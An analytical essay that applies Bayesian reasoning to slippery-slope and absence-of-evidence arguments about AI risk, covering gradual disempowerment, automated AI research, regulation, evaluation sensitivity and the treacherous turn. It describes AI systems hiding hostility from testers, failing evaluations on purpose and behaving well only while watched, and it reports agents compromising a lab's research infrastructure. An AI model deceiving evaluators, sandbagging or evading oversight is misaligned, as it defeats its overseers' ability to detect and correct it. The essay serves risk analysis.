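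Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) followed this up in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* and again found that probability had a robust effect. The more similar the two ends of a slope were, the more likely people were to put them in the same category and the stronger they found the argument. People's confidence in their classifications also predicted how strong they found the argument.

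### Sliding without a change of mind

A slippery slope can also exist when nobody changes their opinion of the outcome. Corner and colleagues give an example from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in which voluntary identity cards lead to compulsory ones because some voters dislike voluntary cards more than either compulsory cards or none at all.

Suppose, for example, that 30% of voters want compulsory cards, with voluntary ones as their second choice. Another 30% want voluntary cards, and would rather have none than compulsory ones. The remaining 40% want no cards. Voluntary cards therefore beat no cards by 60% to 40%. But most of the people who wanted no cards, 25% of all voters, think a half-measure is a waste of money and would now rather make the cards compulsory than keep them voluntary. In the next vote, compulsory cards beat voluntary ones by 55% to 45%.

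If the first vote had been between compulsory cards and none, compulsory cards would have lost 70% to 30%. The opponents of the voluntary scheme were right about where it would lead. The same 70% could still abolish the cards afterwards, so the outcome lasts only if something makes it hard to go back, such as a database the government has already paid for.

This slide doesn't involve the re-evaluation that Corner and colleagues' definition requires, so their definition seems too narrow. The slide also shows that someone can warn about a slippery slope without accusing future voters of being irrational.

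The philosopher David Enoch argued that we should avoid all slippery slope arguments. He reasoned that these arguments are strong when people are bad at maintaining a distinction, but that such people will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery slope arguments from bad ones. Using the good ones will therefore lead us to accept the bad ones. In *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, Corner and Hahn (2007) argue that this objection fails on conceptual and empirical grounds. One problem is that the objection is itself a slippery slope argument, so Enoch's advice would rule it out unless he made an exception for it. The Cardiff experiments also suggest that people can tell stronger slopes from weaker ones, at least in simple cases.

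Enoch's worry is still partly justified, because people don't judge these arguments on their merits alone. Anderson et al. (2025) carried out 15 studies, mostly with everyday arguments, such as that giving in to a crying baby will lead to him ending up in prison. In samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, more conservative people tended to find the arguments more logical, with a modest average correlation of 0.24 across the surveys. People with extreme political views didn't consistently differ from moderates. Anderson et al. link the effect to intuitive thinking. When they told people to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering, the average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale.

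They also removed the middle step from some arguments. People found the argument that spending an extra $5 today would lead to going broke more logical when it included the middle step of spending an extra $20 tomorrow. This resembles the conjunction fallacy. A middle step can reasonably persuade readers if it shows them a route they had overlooked, but it can also persuade them just by making the story flow better. Readers should watch for this in detailed AI scenarios, including those about governments misusing AI laws.

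### Losing control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe in which no AI system stages a takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. People steer them deliberately by voting and shopping, but they also have influence as workers and taxpayers because nobody can replace them. A state has less reason to look after its citizens if it relies on taxing AI profits instead of their work.

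The slide begins with ordinary competition. AI workers are easy to copy and don't get tired, so a company that insists on human labour and close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. As people lose wages, they also lose influence as consumers. They stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them more attractive. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more automation.

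In the milder of two economic outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The milder outcome would also be an AI catastrophe if the loss of control were severe and permanent, although it might not feel like one at first.

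This argument is a slippery slope mainly because each loss of influence makes the next harder to prevent. If so, an estimate of the outcome's probability that treats the steps as independent will be too low. Public opinion may also shift, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because people could keep disliking the outcome while losing the power to stop it.

The incentive to replace workers is the best supported part of the argument. The inference from losing work to permanently losing control is much weaker. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they still vote, own property and influence governments. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that depend on other people's work, and that nobody has seen a society that doesn't depend on human work. This is fair, but it means there is no record from which to estimate how often such a society would abandon its people.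 Someone who expects laws and property rights to survive after people lose their economic bargaining power can accept most of the argument and still give its conclusion a low probability.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If mass unemployment caused a political revolt or destroyed the demand that pays for AI, progress might stall before their loss of power became permanent. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because companies could use their wealth to weaken it. But their argument requires failure to be fairly likely, and this explanation shows only that it is possible.

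Accumulative risk, a related idea from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, has a more abrupt ending. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. There may be no obvious first step to refuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe shock, that a healthy society has a 1% chance of never recovering from it, and that ten disruptions together raise this to 10%. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 0.2% to 2%. Each disruption adds less than 0.2 percentage points on average, so someone who assesses them one at a time may find none worth preventing.

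The argument depends on disruptions doing lasting damage. But smaller failures can also prompt people to fix weaknesses, as sometimes happens after industrial accidents, in which case the ten disruptions might leave society better prepared for the shock. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly the disruptions arrive and whether people can tell what caused them.

### Handing AI research to AI

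The invented chain about automated research began with a 60% chance that agents would take over most of the work. OpenAI has published measurements relevant to this step in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which examines how its coding agents are speeding up the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

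This is strong evidence that agents are doing more of the work, but better agents may not explain all of the rise. The mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Agents' performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate on checking training runs but a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference (running finished models).

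In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) stated that people still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. By November, the division of labour between people and agents was less clear. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

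If all this raises the first probability in the chain from 60% to 90%, the probability of the whole chain rises from 6% to 9%. Even if agents were certain to take over most AI research, the chain's probability would be only 10%, because the later steps are as doubtful as before.

There is less evidence that progress will become too fast for people to follow. The Rundown AI reports that METR, the testing organisation, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). That is a real acceleration, but still far from progress that nobody can follow. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of it, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the gains may not extend to research with vaguer goals. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and describes computing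 power as another limit.

Checking training runs is among the tasks that agents do best, and one purpose of these checks is to catch unsafe behaviour. Handing the task to agents could therefore weaken human oversight as well as save time. Whether oversight weakens depends on what people still check themselves, which a success rate doesn't measure.

The success rates are hardly evidence for the last step, in which systems with harmful goals take control. Systems could get better at finishing research tasks whether their goals are harmful or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who infers "we are losing control" directly from "agents complete 46% of these tasks" has skipped the steps that most need support.

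The mechanism from the Finnish experiment may also operate here. A manager who has accepted agents doing three-hour tasks may see little difference between those and four-hour tasks, and OpenAI says that its researchers are increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. But a company that lets agents write code isn't logically committed to letting them decide what to deploy. It can require people to make certain decisions, however long the agents' tasks become. In Hinton's terms, other principles remain available, though competition could lead people to abandon them.

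### Can people stop partway?

Many people answer all these slippery slope arguments by saying that someone will stop before the bottom. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. People can decide whether to build a superintelligent system, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, and whether to give the system access to weapons of mass destruction. If it becomes threatening, they can switch it off. Pinker's advice to anyone worried about a doomsday computer is "don't build one".

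The argument's conclusion is that people can prevent a catastrophe. This is a reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't show how likely people are to prevent it. A driver approaching a cliff can brake, for example, but may not have seen the cliff.

Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are unlikely to prevent catastrophe. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It might earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument is convincing for a system with all these abilities, but less so for the weaker systems that would come first if progress were gradual. People might learn from stopping those weaker systems.

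Swoboda and colleagues find the decision not to build superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers understand little about how their systems work, and companies that profit from AI have a motive to play down the risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that a 2023 open letter called for.

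The more recent evidence from OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed. In July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment. So a leading company can stop, at least briefly, but OpenAI did so only after something had gone wrong, and some other research continued.

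In August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions because of evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the reduction. The restrictions moved work away from the model that caused concern, which was presumably their main purpose, but did much less to slow AI development overall. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The argument for mandatory rules is that, without them, one company's pause may just give its competitors time to catch up.

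In the invented chain, a checkpoint with a 50% chance of working would cut the 6% to 3%. If it applied to rival companies too, it would also cut the 5% to 2.5%, and the first step would then add half a percentage point. But if the original probabilities already allowed for people intervening, this adjustment counts the same safeguard twice.

Checkpoints are a weaker reply to gradual disempowerment, because there may be no moment when the danger is obvious. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI causing their extinction and turn off the computers. (He later said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.) People would probably notice an attack, but they might not recognise the automation of one more office as the point to stop. Any company that did stop would still face competition from the rest.

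### From AI regulation to oppressive control

A similar argument can be made against regulating AI. A government would start by requiring reports on the most powerful AI models, then license developers, monitor anyone with a large computer, and end up controlling what people may build, read and say. If that control became permanent, it could be almost as bad as some AI catastrophes, so the stakes alone don't justify dismissing the argument.

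It also has plausible mechanisms. If a rule covers the largest models, slightly smaller ones are the natural next case. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A supporter of wider regulation could use the same point to argue for covering those models too. Volokh's mechanism could also operate, if companies that would prefer no rules came to prefer strict national licensing to a costly patchwork of partial rules.

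The logical version of this slope is weak. A reporting requirement might break the principle that people can develop software without telling the government, but people could still oppose censorship or mass surveillance by appealing to free speech and privacy. Similarly, people can oppose marriage between siblings without relying on the old definition of marriage.

Like the argument about automated research, the causal version is weakest in its later steps. Someone who assigned its steps 60%, 50%, 50% and 40% would again get 6%, and would again have to subtract the chance of oppression without the first step. A government that wants to use AI against its citizens can begin without a safety law. But a licensing office with access to companies' computers would be useful to such a government, so the first step could make oppression more likely.

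People can stop partway down the regulation slope too, as Newsom's veto shows. Anyone who trusts voters to stop on only one of the two slopes, regulation or AI catastrophe, should explain the difference. One possible difference is that legislators can repeal a law, but people may be unable to switch off a superintelligent system. That difference shrinks if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because a government with AI police and tax revenue from AI would depend less on its citizens' consent. The regulation slope is therefore most dangerous in a world already partway down the slope to AI catastrophe.

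Refusing the first step also carries risk in both cases. Suppose a reporting rule would reduce the probability of AI catastrophe from 6% to 5% and increase the probability of permanent oppression from 1% to 1.5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the rule is worth having as long as its other drawbacks are small. It wouldn't be worth having if it increased the probability of oppression to 3%. Nobody has measured these effects, but the design of the rule can change them. The students in the Finnish experiment had only examples to go by, so each decision changed the next one. A law with a fixed threshold, narrow powers and an expiry date would make the later steps harder while still giving the government the reports it needs.

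## Arguments from ignorance

People can stop partway down a slippery slope only if they notice the danger in time, and AI developers look for danger mostly by testing. Concluding that a model is safe because a test found nothing is an argument from ignorance. Such an argument can be worthless or very good, as the ghost and drug trial examples showed.

### What a clean result is worth

The textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, according to Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*. Their analysis uses a drug trial. Let T be the claim that a drug is toxic, and e the observation of a toxic effect in the trial. The strength of "the trial found no toxic effect, so the drug is not toxic" is the probability that the drug is not toxic, given that the trial found nothing:

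P(not-T | not-e) = P(not-e | not-T) × P(not-T) ÷ [P(not-e | not-T) × P(not-T) + P(not-e | T) × P(T)]

This is Bayes' rule with the lack of a finding as the evidence. The answer depends on the prior, P(T), and on two properties of the trial. Its sensitivity, P(e | T), is the chance that it detects toxicity when there is some. Its false-alarm rate, P(e | not-T), is the chance that it reports toxicity when there is none. Subtracting each from one gives the probability that the trial finds nothing, first if there is toxicity and then if there isn't.

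Now suppose a developer tests a new AI model for a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer gives a 10% prior probability that the model has it, and the test raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. These inputs are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much depends on sensitivity:

| Dangers the test catches | Probability of danger after a clean result | Probability of danger after an alarm |
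|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

The first row can be checked with a thousand hypothetical models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test misses 10 of those and correctly clears 855 of the 900 harmless ones, so 10 of the 865 models with clean results are dangerous.

The test in the last row is as likely to raise an alarm for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, so its results are not evidence of either. A model that passes is still 90% likely to be harmless, as it was before the test. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a model passed the test and is probably harmless, even though passing did not raise that probability.

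Alarms are often stronger evidence than clean results. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) explains that many clinical and psychological tests rarely raise false alarms but miss quite a few real cases. If a test catches 70% of toxic drugs and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the prior probability of toxicity is 50%, then a drug that raises an alarm is 93% likely to be toxic, while a drug with a clean result is only 76% likely to be non-toxic. Testers can shift this balance by lowering the threshold for an alarm, which catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms.

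### No evidence against, no evidence for, no evidence either way

Hahn distinguishes three forms of the argument from ignorance by imagining a language textbook. The book might say that a construction exists, say that it doesn't, or not mention it. Someone could argue that the construction exists because the book doesn't deny it, or that it doesn't exist because the book doesn't affirm it. The third form draws a conclusion from the book not mentioning the construction at all. One set of probabilities determines the strength of all three arguments.

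An inspector's report on an AI model works the same way. Suppose these are the chances of each kind of report:

| | Report says the model has the capability | Report says it lacks it | Report doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Model lacks it | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A reader who starts from a 50% prior and learns only that the report doesn't deny the capability should think it 56% likely that the model has it. If the reader learns only that the report doesn't affirm the capability, they should think it 69% likely that the model lacks it. If they learn that the report doesn't mention the capability at all, that probability should be 67%.

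So a report that doesn't mention the capability is evidence that the model lacks it, yet someone could truthfully describe the report as "containing no evidence against the capability" and make a listener more inclined to think the model has it. The remedy is to use everything one knows, which *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) makes a condition of arguing from absence. For example, a lack of bear tracks around a cabin normally suggests that no bear has visited, but not to someone who knows that a friend staying there covers up any tracks.

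An argument from ignorance is also stronger when the record is more complete. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and hearing that he hasn't said he isn't. This means little if nobody has replied, but if everyone has, Smith is coming. The argument about ghosts has the same form but is much worse because our tests for ghosts are insensitive and most people start with a low prior for ghosts.

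### How people rate these arguments

Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment used dialogues on two topics. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and fifty studies more convincing than one. They also considered how strongly the listener in the dialogue already believed the conclusion.

Hahn and colleagues then tested four new topics, including cloning and the privatisation of public transport, with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. This time they varied the reliability of the source. For privatisation, the source was either a non-governmental research body or passers-by in a television street interview. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. Positive and negative arguments differed much less, averaging 4.53 and 4.27. However, the negative privatisation dialogue argued that privatisation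 is not beneficial, which isn't quite the same as failing to find a benefit, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of sources than about arguments from an absence of evidence.

Their second experiment tested arguments from absence directly. Seventy-two students judged arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. Arguments with the form of the ghost example (the record doesn't deny it, so it is true) averaged 3.36. That is well above zero, though people seldom give an argument no credit. The library result is more telling because it shows that the supposedly fallacious form can be the stronger one. Students gave 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say otherwise, and only 4.0 to the argument that it wasn't there because the catalogue didn't say it was.

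A source's omissions can also count against a claim. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed 95 students an application to study mathematics at university. When the applicant's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the students lowered their ratings of him. The same remark from a tutor who saw him once a term had no reliable effect, presumably because the tutor wouldn't have known about his maths. When the teacher had already praised his mathematics, the remark raised his ratings. By the same reasoning, a safety report that praises a model's politeness but omits weapons tests should worry readers if the developer would normally have run those tests.

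What people infer from silence also depends on the silent person's motives. In the first study in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about whether the government's tax policy had worked. They took the silence as a sign that it hadn't, and as a stronger sign when the politician was the finance minister or was speaking in a parliament where lying was illegal. A probabilistic model predicted the average answers in the eight scenarios very closely.

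These results suggest that people attend to the right things, but they don't show that people can estimate the sensitivity of an unfamiliar test, as most arguments about AI require them to do.

### "Nobody has proved AI safe, so it is dangerous"

This argument's force depends on how likely a safe AI system is to have been proven safe by now. If nobody knows how to prove that any large AI system is safe, then safe and dangerous systems alike lack proofs, and the missing proof is no evidence of danger. Even if one in fifty safe systems would have a proof by now, the lack of one would raise a 10% probability of danger only to 10.2%. The missing proof is therefore almost no evidence of danger, whatever the prior. The picnic argument has the same form but is a good one once everyone has replied, so the weakness here comes from the probabilities and not the form.

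The argument "Nobody has proved AI dangerous, so it is safe" has the same defect if only a catastrophe could conclusively prove the danger. Each argument also leaves out half of an inconclusive record, as the reader does by reporting only that the inspector didn't deny the capability.

A better version of the argument starts from a failed search for evidence of safety. Suppose researchers had tried for years to make a safety case that convinced independent experts, and that by now they would have succeeded for 40% of safe approaches and no dangerous ones. Their failure would then be evidence of danger, but it would raise the probability only from 10% to 16%, which is far too low to conclude that AI is dangerous.

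### "No catastrophe has happened, so none will"

The standard case for AI catastrophe is about systems able to prevail over people. If earlier systems couldn't do that, we would expect no catastrophe so far, whether or not later systems are dangerous. Similarly, a bridge's ten-year record of carrying cars is better evidence that it will carry another car than that it will carry a tank. Suppose that, if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, there was only a 5% chance of it happening by now. The lack of a catastrophe so far should then lower a 10% probability of catastrophe to about 9.5%.

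A record without AI disasters is stronger evidence of safety if danger grows gradually with ability. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of being catastrophic, split equally between two possibilities. In one, danger grows gradually, and weaker systems would already have had a 60% chance of causing a disaster with many deaths. In the other, danger appears suddenly once systems are strong enough. If no such disaster has happened, the 10% falls to 7.2%. Sudden danger now makes up 71% of the remaining risk, up from half, because the lack of earlier disasters isn't evidence against it.

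Smaller failures are more informative, because weaker systems can cause them. Some have already happened, such as when AI agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026. Someone who cites the absence of a catastrophe has to count such incidents too.

People also disagree about whether survival can be evidence at all. As with King's trend in consumption, nobody would be here to examine the record if a catastrophe had killed everyone. Some conclude that the record is worthless as evidence, since any observers would see a record of survival however great the danger was. Others reply with a thought experiment in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed their own death, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

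The second side has the better argument. Suppose the inhabitants of 200 planets develop a risky technology. On 100 of the planets it has a 10% chance each year of killing everyone, and on the other 100 it has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, people remain on about 35 of the first group and 99 of the second. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should put the probability of the dangerous kind at 26%, down from 50%. The sceptics would be right if the survivor had learned only that someone somewhere was still alive, because that was practically certain already.

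People who were alive before advanced AI can reason like this about a single planet, because they were already there to make a prediction and could have died. Ancient dangers that would have prevented observers from ever existing are harder to reason about, and philosophers still disagree about them. This dispute has limited importance for AI because it doesn't apply to a permanent loss of control that people survive, or to disasters that kill only some people. Survival is also weak evidence in any case if the AI systems so far couldn't have killed everyone.

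### "Evaluations found no dangerous capability, so the model is safe"

Some arguments from ignorance rest on a search for evidence. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this conclusion is probably correct, but gives several reasons to doubt the sensitivity of the tests. Much of the evidence came from human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

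One automated task, designing RNA sequences, may have understated what the model could do. Human participants had up to two or three hours, and the model had a budget of one million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes). The review compares the price of those tokens with a research scientist's pay and estimates that the humans had two to ten times the resources. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these particular risks. These objections don't show that the model has the capability, but readers should give the clean result less weight than they would give the same result from a more generous test with outside checks.

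Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If ten independent tests each catch 30% of dangers and have a 5% false-alarm rate, clean results on all ten reduce a 10% probability of danger to about 0.5%. But if every test misses the same dangers because nobody gave the model enough time, the nine tests after the first add nothing, and the probability falls only to 7.6%.

Developers can do something about sensitivity. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it also tested versions without safety training, which might otherwise have refused to show what they could do. It then counted the scores of every version it had tested, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Counting the best performance of several versions catches more dangers, though it also makes false alarms more likely. Another option is to give a model the capability on purpose and see whether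 the test finds it. (A system might also behave well because people are testing it, which is a separate problem.)

Even a perfect test for one capability doesn't show that a model is safe. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and the clean result was for a higher threshold. Suppose a developer's 10% prior covers five equally likely dangers, but its tests look for only three. If the tests catch 90% of those three, a clean result leaves a 4.9% probability that the model is dangerous, about four times what the developer would calculate if it assumed the tests covered all five.

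### "We cannot rule the danger out, so we should act as if it were real"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, aim to make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for dangerous help with weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". In remarks to Time magazine quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough for caution.

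Kaplan was right to distinguish these claims. "We can't rule it out" is a poor reason to believe in a danger, because it shows only that the probability isn't zero. Anthropic had better evidence, including that its model did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses. But a small probability can be reason enough to act. Suppose some safeguards cost one unit, misuse of a dangerous model would do a thousand units of harm, and the safeguards would prevent half of that harm. They are worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%. The developer whose sensitive test was negative, leaving a 1.2% probability of danger, should therefore keep the safeguards and believe that the model is very probably harmless.

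"Act as if it were real" is too demanding, though. Safeguards that would be worth up to 500 units if the danger were certain are worth about 6 at a probability of 1.2%. The slogan also sets no minimum probability, which it would need to avoid Pascalian reasoning, since people can rarely rule anything out completely.

Anthropic's rule was narrower than the slogan "cannot rule out" suggests, because it relied on an assessment that a model could pass. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company must strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Under the same process, Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and ruled out the need for an even higher level of protection for Opus 4.

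This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a model is below the threshold. *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) argues that the idea belongs mainly to settings like law, where people have to make a practical decision. A court must convict or acquit, so it needs a standard such as "beyond reasonable doubt" and a rule about who loses if the evidence falls short. In a discussion, people often want to adjust their degree of belief, so they may not need a threshold. Someone whose degree of belief falls from 10% to 7.6% after a mediocre test has learned something, even if neither side has proved its case.

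*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that everyday argument shares enough structure with law for the legal model to be useful. It discusses an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in a property and B opposes it. If M stays in doubt, M won't invest, so A bears the risk of failing to persuade. But the example also fits Hahn and Oaksford's view, because M has to decide what to do with the money. M's doubt favours B only because M will keep the money unless persuaded to invest, and it isn't evidence that the property is a bad investment.

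For AI, "the burden is on the developer" can therefore be a sensible rule for releasing models without being a reason to think them dangerous. The costs and the prior determine how heavy that burden should be. With the 0.2% threshold, a 10% prior and a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer could drop the safeguards after a clean result only if the test caught more than 98% of dangers. Lowering the prior to 1% would reduce the required detection rate to just over 81%.

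Anthropic has since changed its rule for action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that earlier versions of the company's policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on, the world may end up less safe. If that is right, a pause prevents less harm, so a higher probability of danger is needed to justify it. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, and it depends on the rivals being less careful. It is not a reason to think the company's models are less dangerous.

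A later statement was about belief. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Greater uncertainty can justify raising a low estimate. If a company was sure that a risk was 0.1%, then came to see a one in ten chance that it was really 5%, its overall probability would rise to about 0.6%, crossing the 0.2% threshold in the safeguards example. But "very low" and "low" aren't numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's revision crosses any threshold for acting differently.

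## Hypotheses that fit whatever is observed

The calculations about clean test results assumed that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a hostile AI clever enough to realise that people were testing it would behave well until it was too strong for them to stop. He calls its change of behaviour at that point the treacherous turn. Such a system might also fail some tests on purpose so that its abilities alarmed nobody. It might even let its developers shut it down if it expected them to replace it with a system that had similar goals.

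Critics complain that this makes the warning immune to evidence, because an AI that misbehaves counts as dangerous and one that behaves well counts as hiding something. That reasoning is a mistake, but people can believe that a treacherous turn is possible without reasoning that way.

### A comparison with belief in God

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds the same move in the philosophy of religion. One argument against God's existence starts from suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. If the suffering seems to serve no greater good, it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about possible goods and evils to conclude that suffering is pointless because it seems so, and that God may have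 reasons beyond human understanding.

The argument about AI has a similar structure. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Critics answer that developers can keep a new system in a sealed environment, test it repeatedly, and release it only if it seems benevolent. Bostrom replies that seeming benevolent doesn't show that the system is benevolent, because it may be following a longer-term plan than people can understand. Both defences assume that people can't infer a vastly superior mind's intentions from what they observe.

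Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. In their view, a sceptical theist who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should wonder whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Sceptical theists dispute this. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn raises a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, one may already have done so. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, for example, may have been waiting for an opportunity to act.

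Danaher considers two opposite conclusions without choosing between them. The first is that the idea of the treacherous turn needs revising, because it commits people to absurd suspicions. The idea resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in daily life, so developers should keep relying on careful testing. The second is that if Bostrom is right about what a superintelligence could do, people should be even more worried than he is and stop all AI research now. A difference from theology supports this conclusion. God supposedly made everything, so everything is some evidence of God's intentions, but tests in a sealed environment reveal much less about an AI.

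Both look less compelling once we ask how probable the deception is. Suspecting Watson is absurd because a quiz program almost certainly lacked the abilities needed for such a deception, but suspecting a far more capable system is less absurd. Hume's example also lacks a mechanism, whereas developers train AI systems to produce behaviour that people approve of, so the systems' behaviour and goals might differ. The treacherous turn doesn't by itself justify stopping all research, because it explains why tests could miss hostility but gives no reason to expect it.

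### Good and bad behaviour can't both confirm hostility

Let H be the claim that a system is secretly hostile. Before a test, the probability of H must equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is:

P(H) = P(H | good) × P(good) + P(H | bad) × P(bad)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The first product is the probability that the system is hostile and behaves well, and the second is the probability that it is hostile and behaves badly. These are the only two ways it can be hostile. If one result would raise the probability of H, the other must lower it, so someone who expects to become more suspicious after either result should already be more suspicious.

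Suppose the prior probability of hidden hostility is 10%, and that good behaviour is 95% likely from a hostile system and 99% likely from a harmless one. Among 1,000 systems, 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 891 of the 900 harmless ones would behave well. Good behaviour therefore lowers the probability of hostility to 95 in 986, or about 9.6%, while bad behaviour raises it to 5 in 14, or about 36%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each behaviour occurs, is still 10% because good behaviour is so much more common.

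With these numbers, someone who is barely reassured by a clean test and greatly alarmed by a failed one is reasoning correctly. They would be wrong to treat the clean test as a sign of hostility and raise their probability above 10%. That inference is structurally weak, because no prior makes it consistent to count both results as evidence of hostility.

If each test in a series gave an independent chance of exposing a hostile system, a hundred clean results would reduce the 10% probability of hostility to about 0.2%. But a treacherous system's good behaviour would all come from one plan, so the results would not be independent. Suppose half of hostile systems misbehave in 10% of tests and the other half never do, while harmless systems misbehave by accident in 1%. A hundred clean results would then raise the probability of hostility to about 13%, because a harmless system would probably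 have misbehaved at least once. The averaging rule allows this only if some less clean record would lower the probability, and here a record with one or two slips would bring it close to zero.

### Predicting little and changing the prediction

A hypothesis such as "this system is hostile but hides it well" can survive many tests because it predicts very little. Few results count much for or against it, so its probability stays close to where it began. The hypothesis is therefore unhelpful, though someone can propose it honestly.

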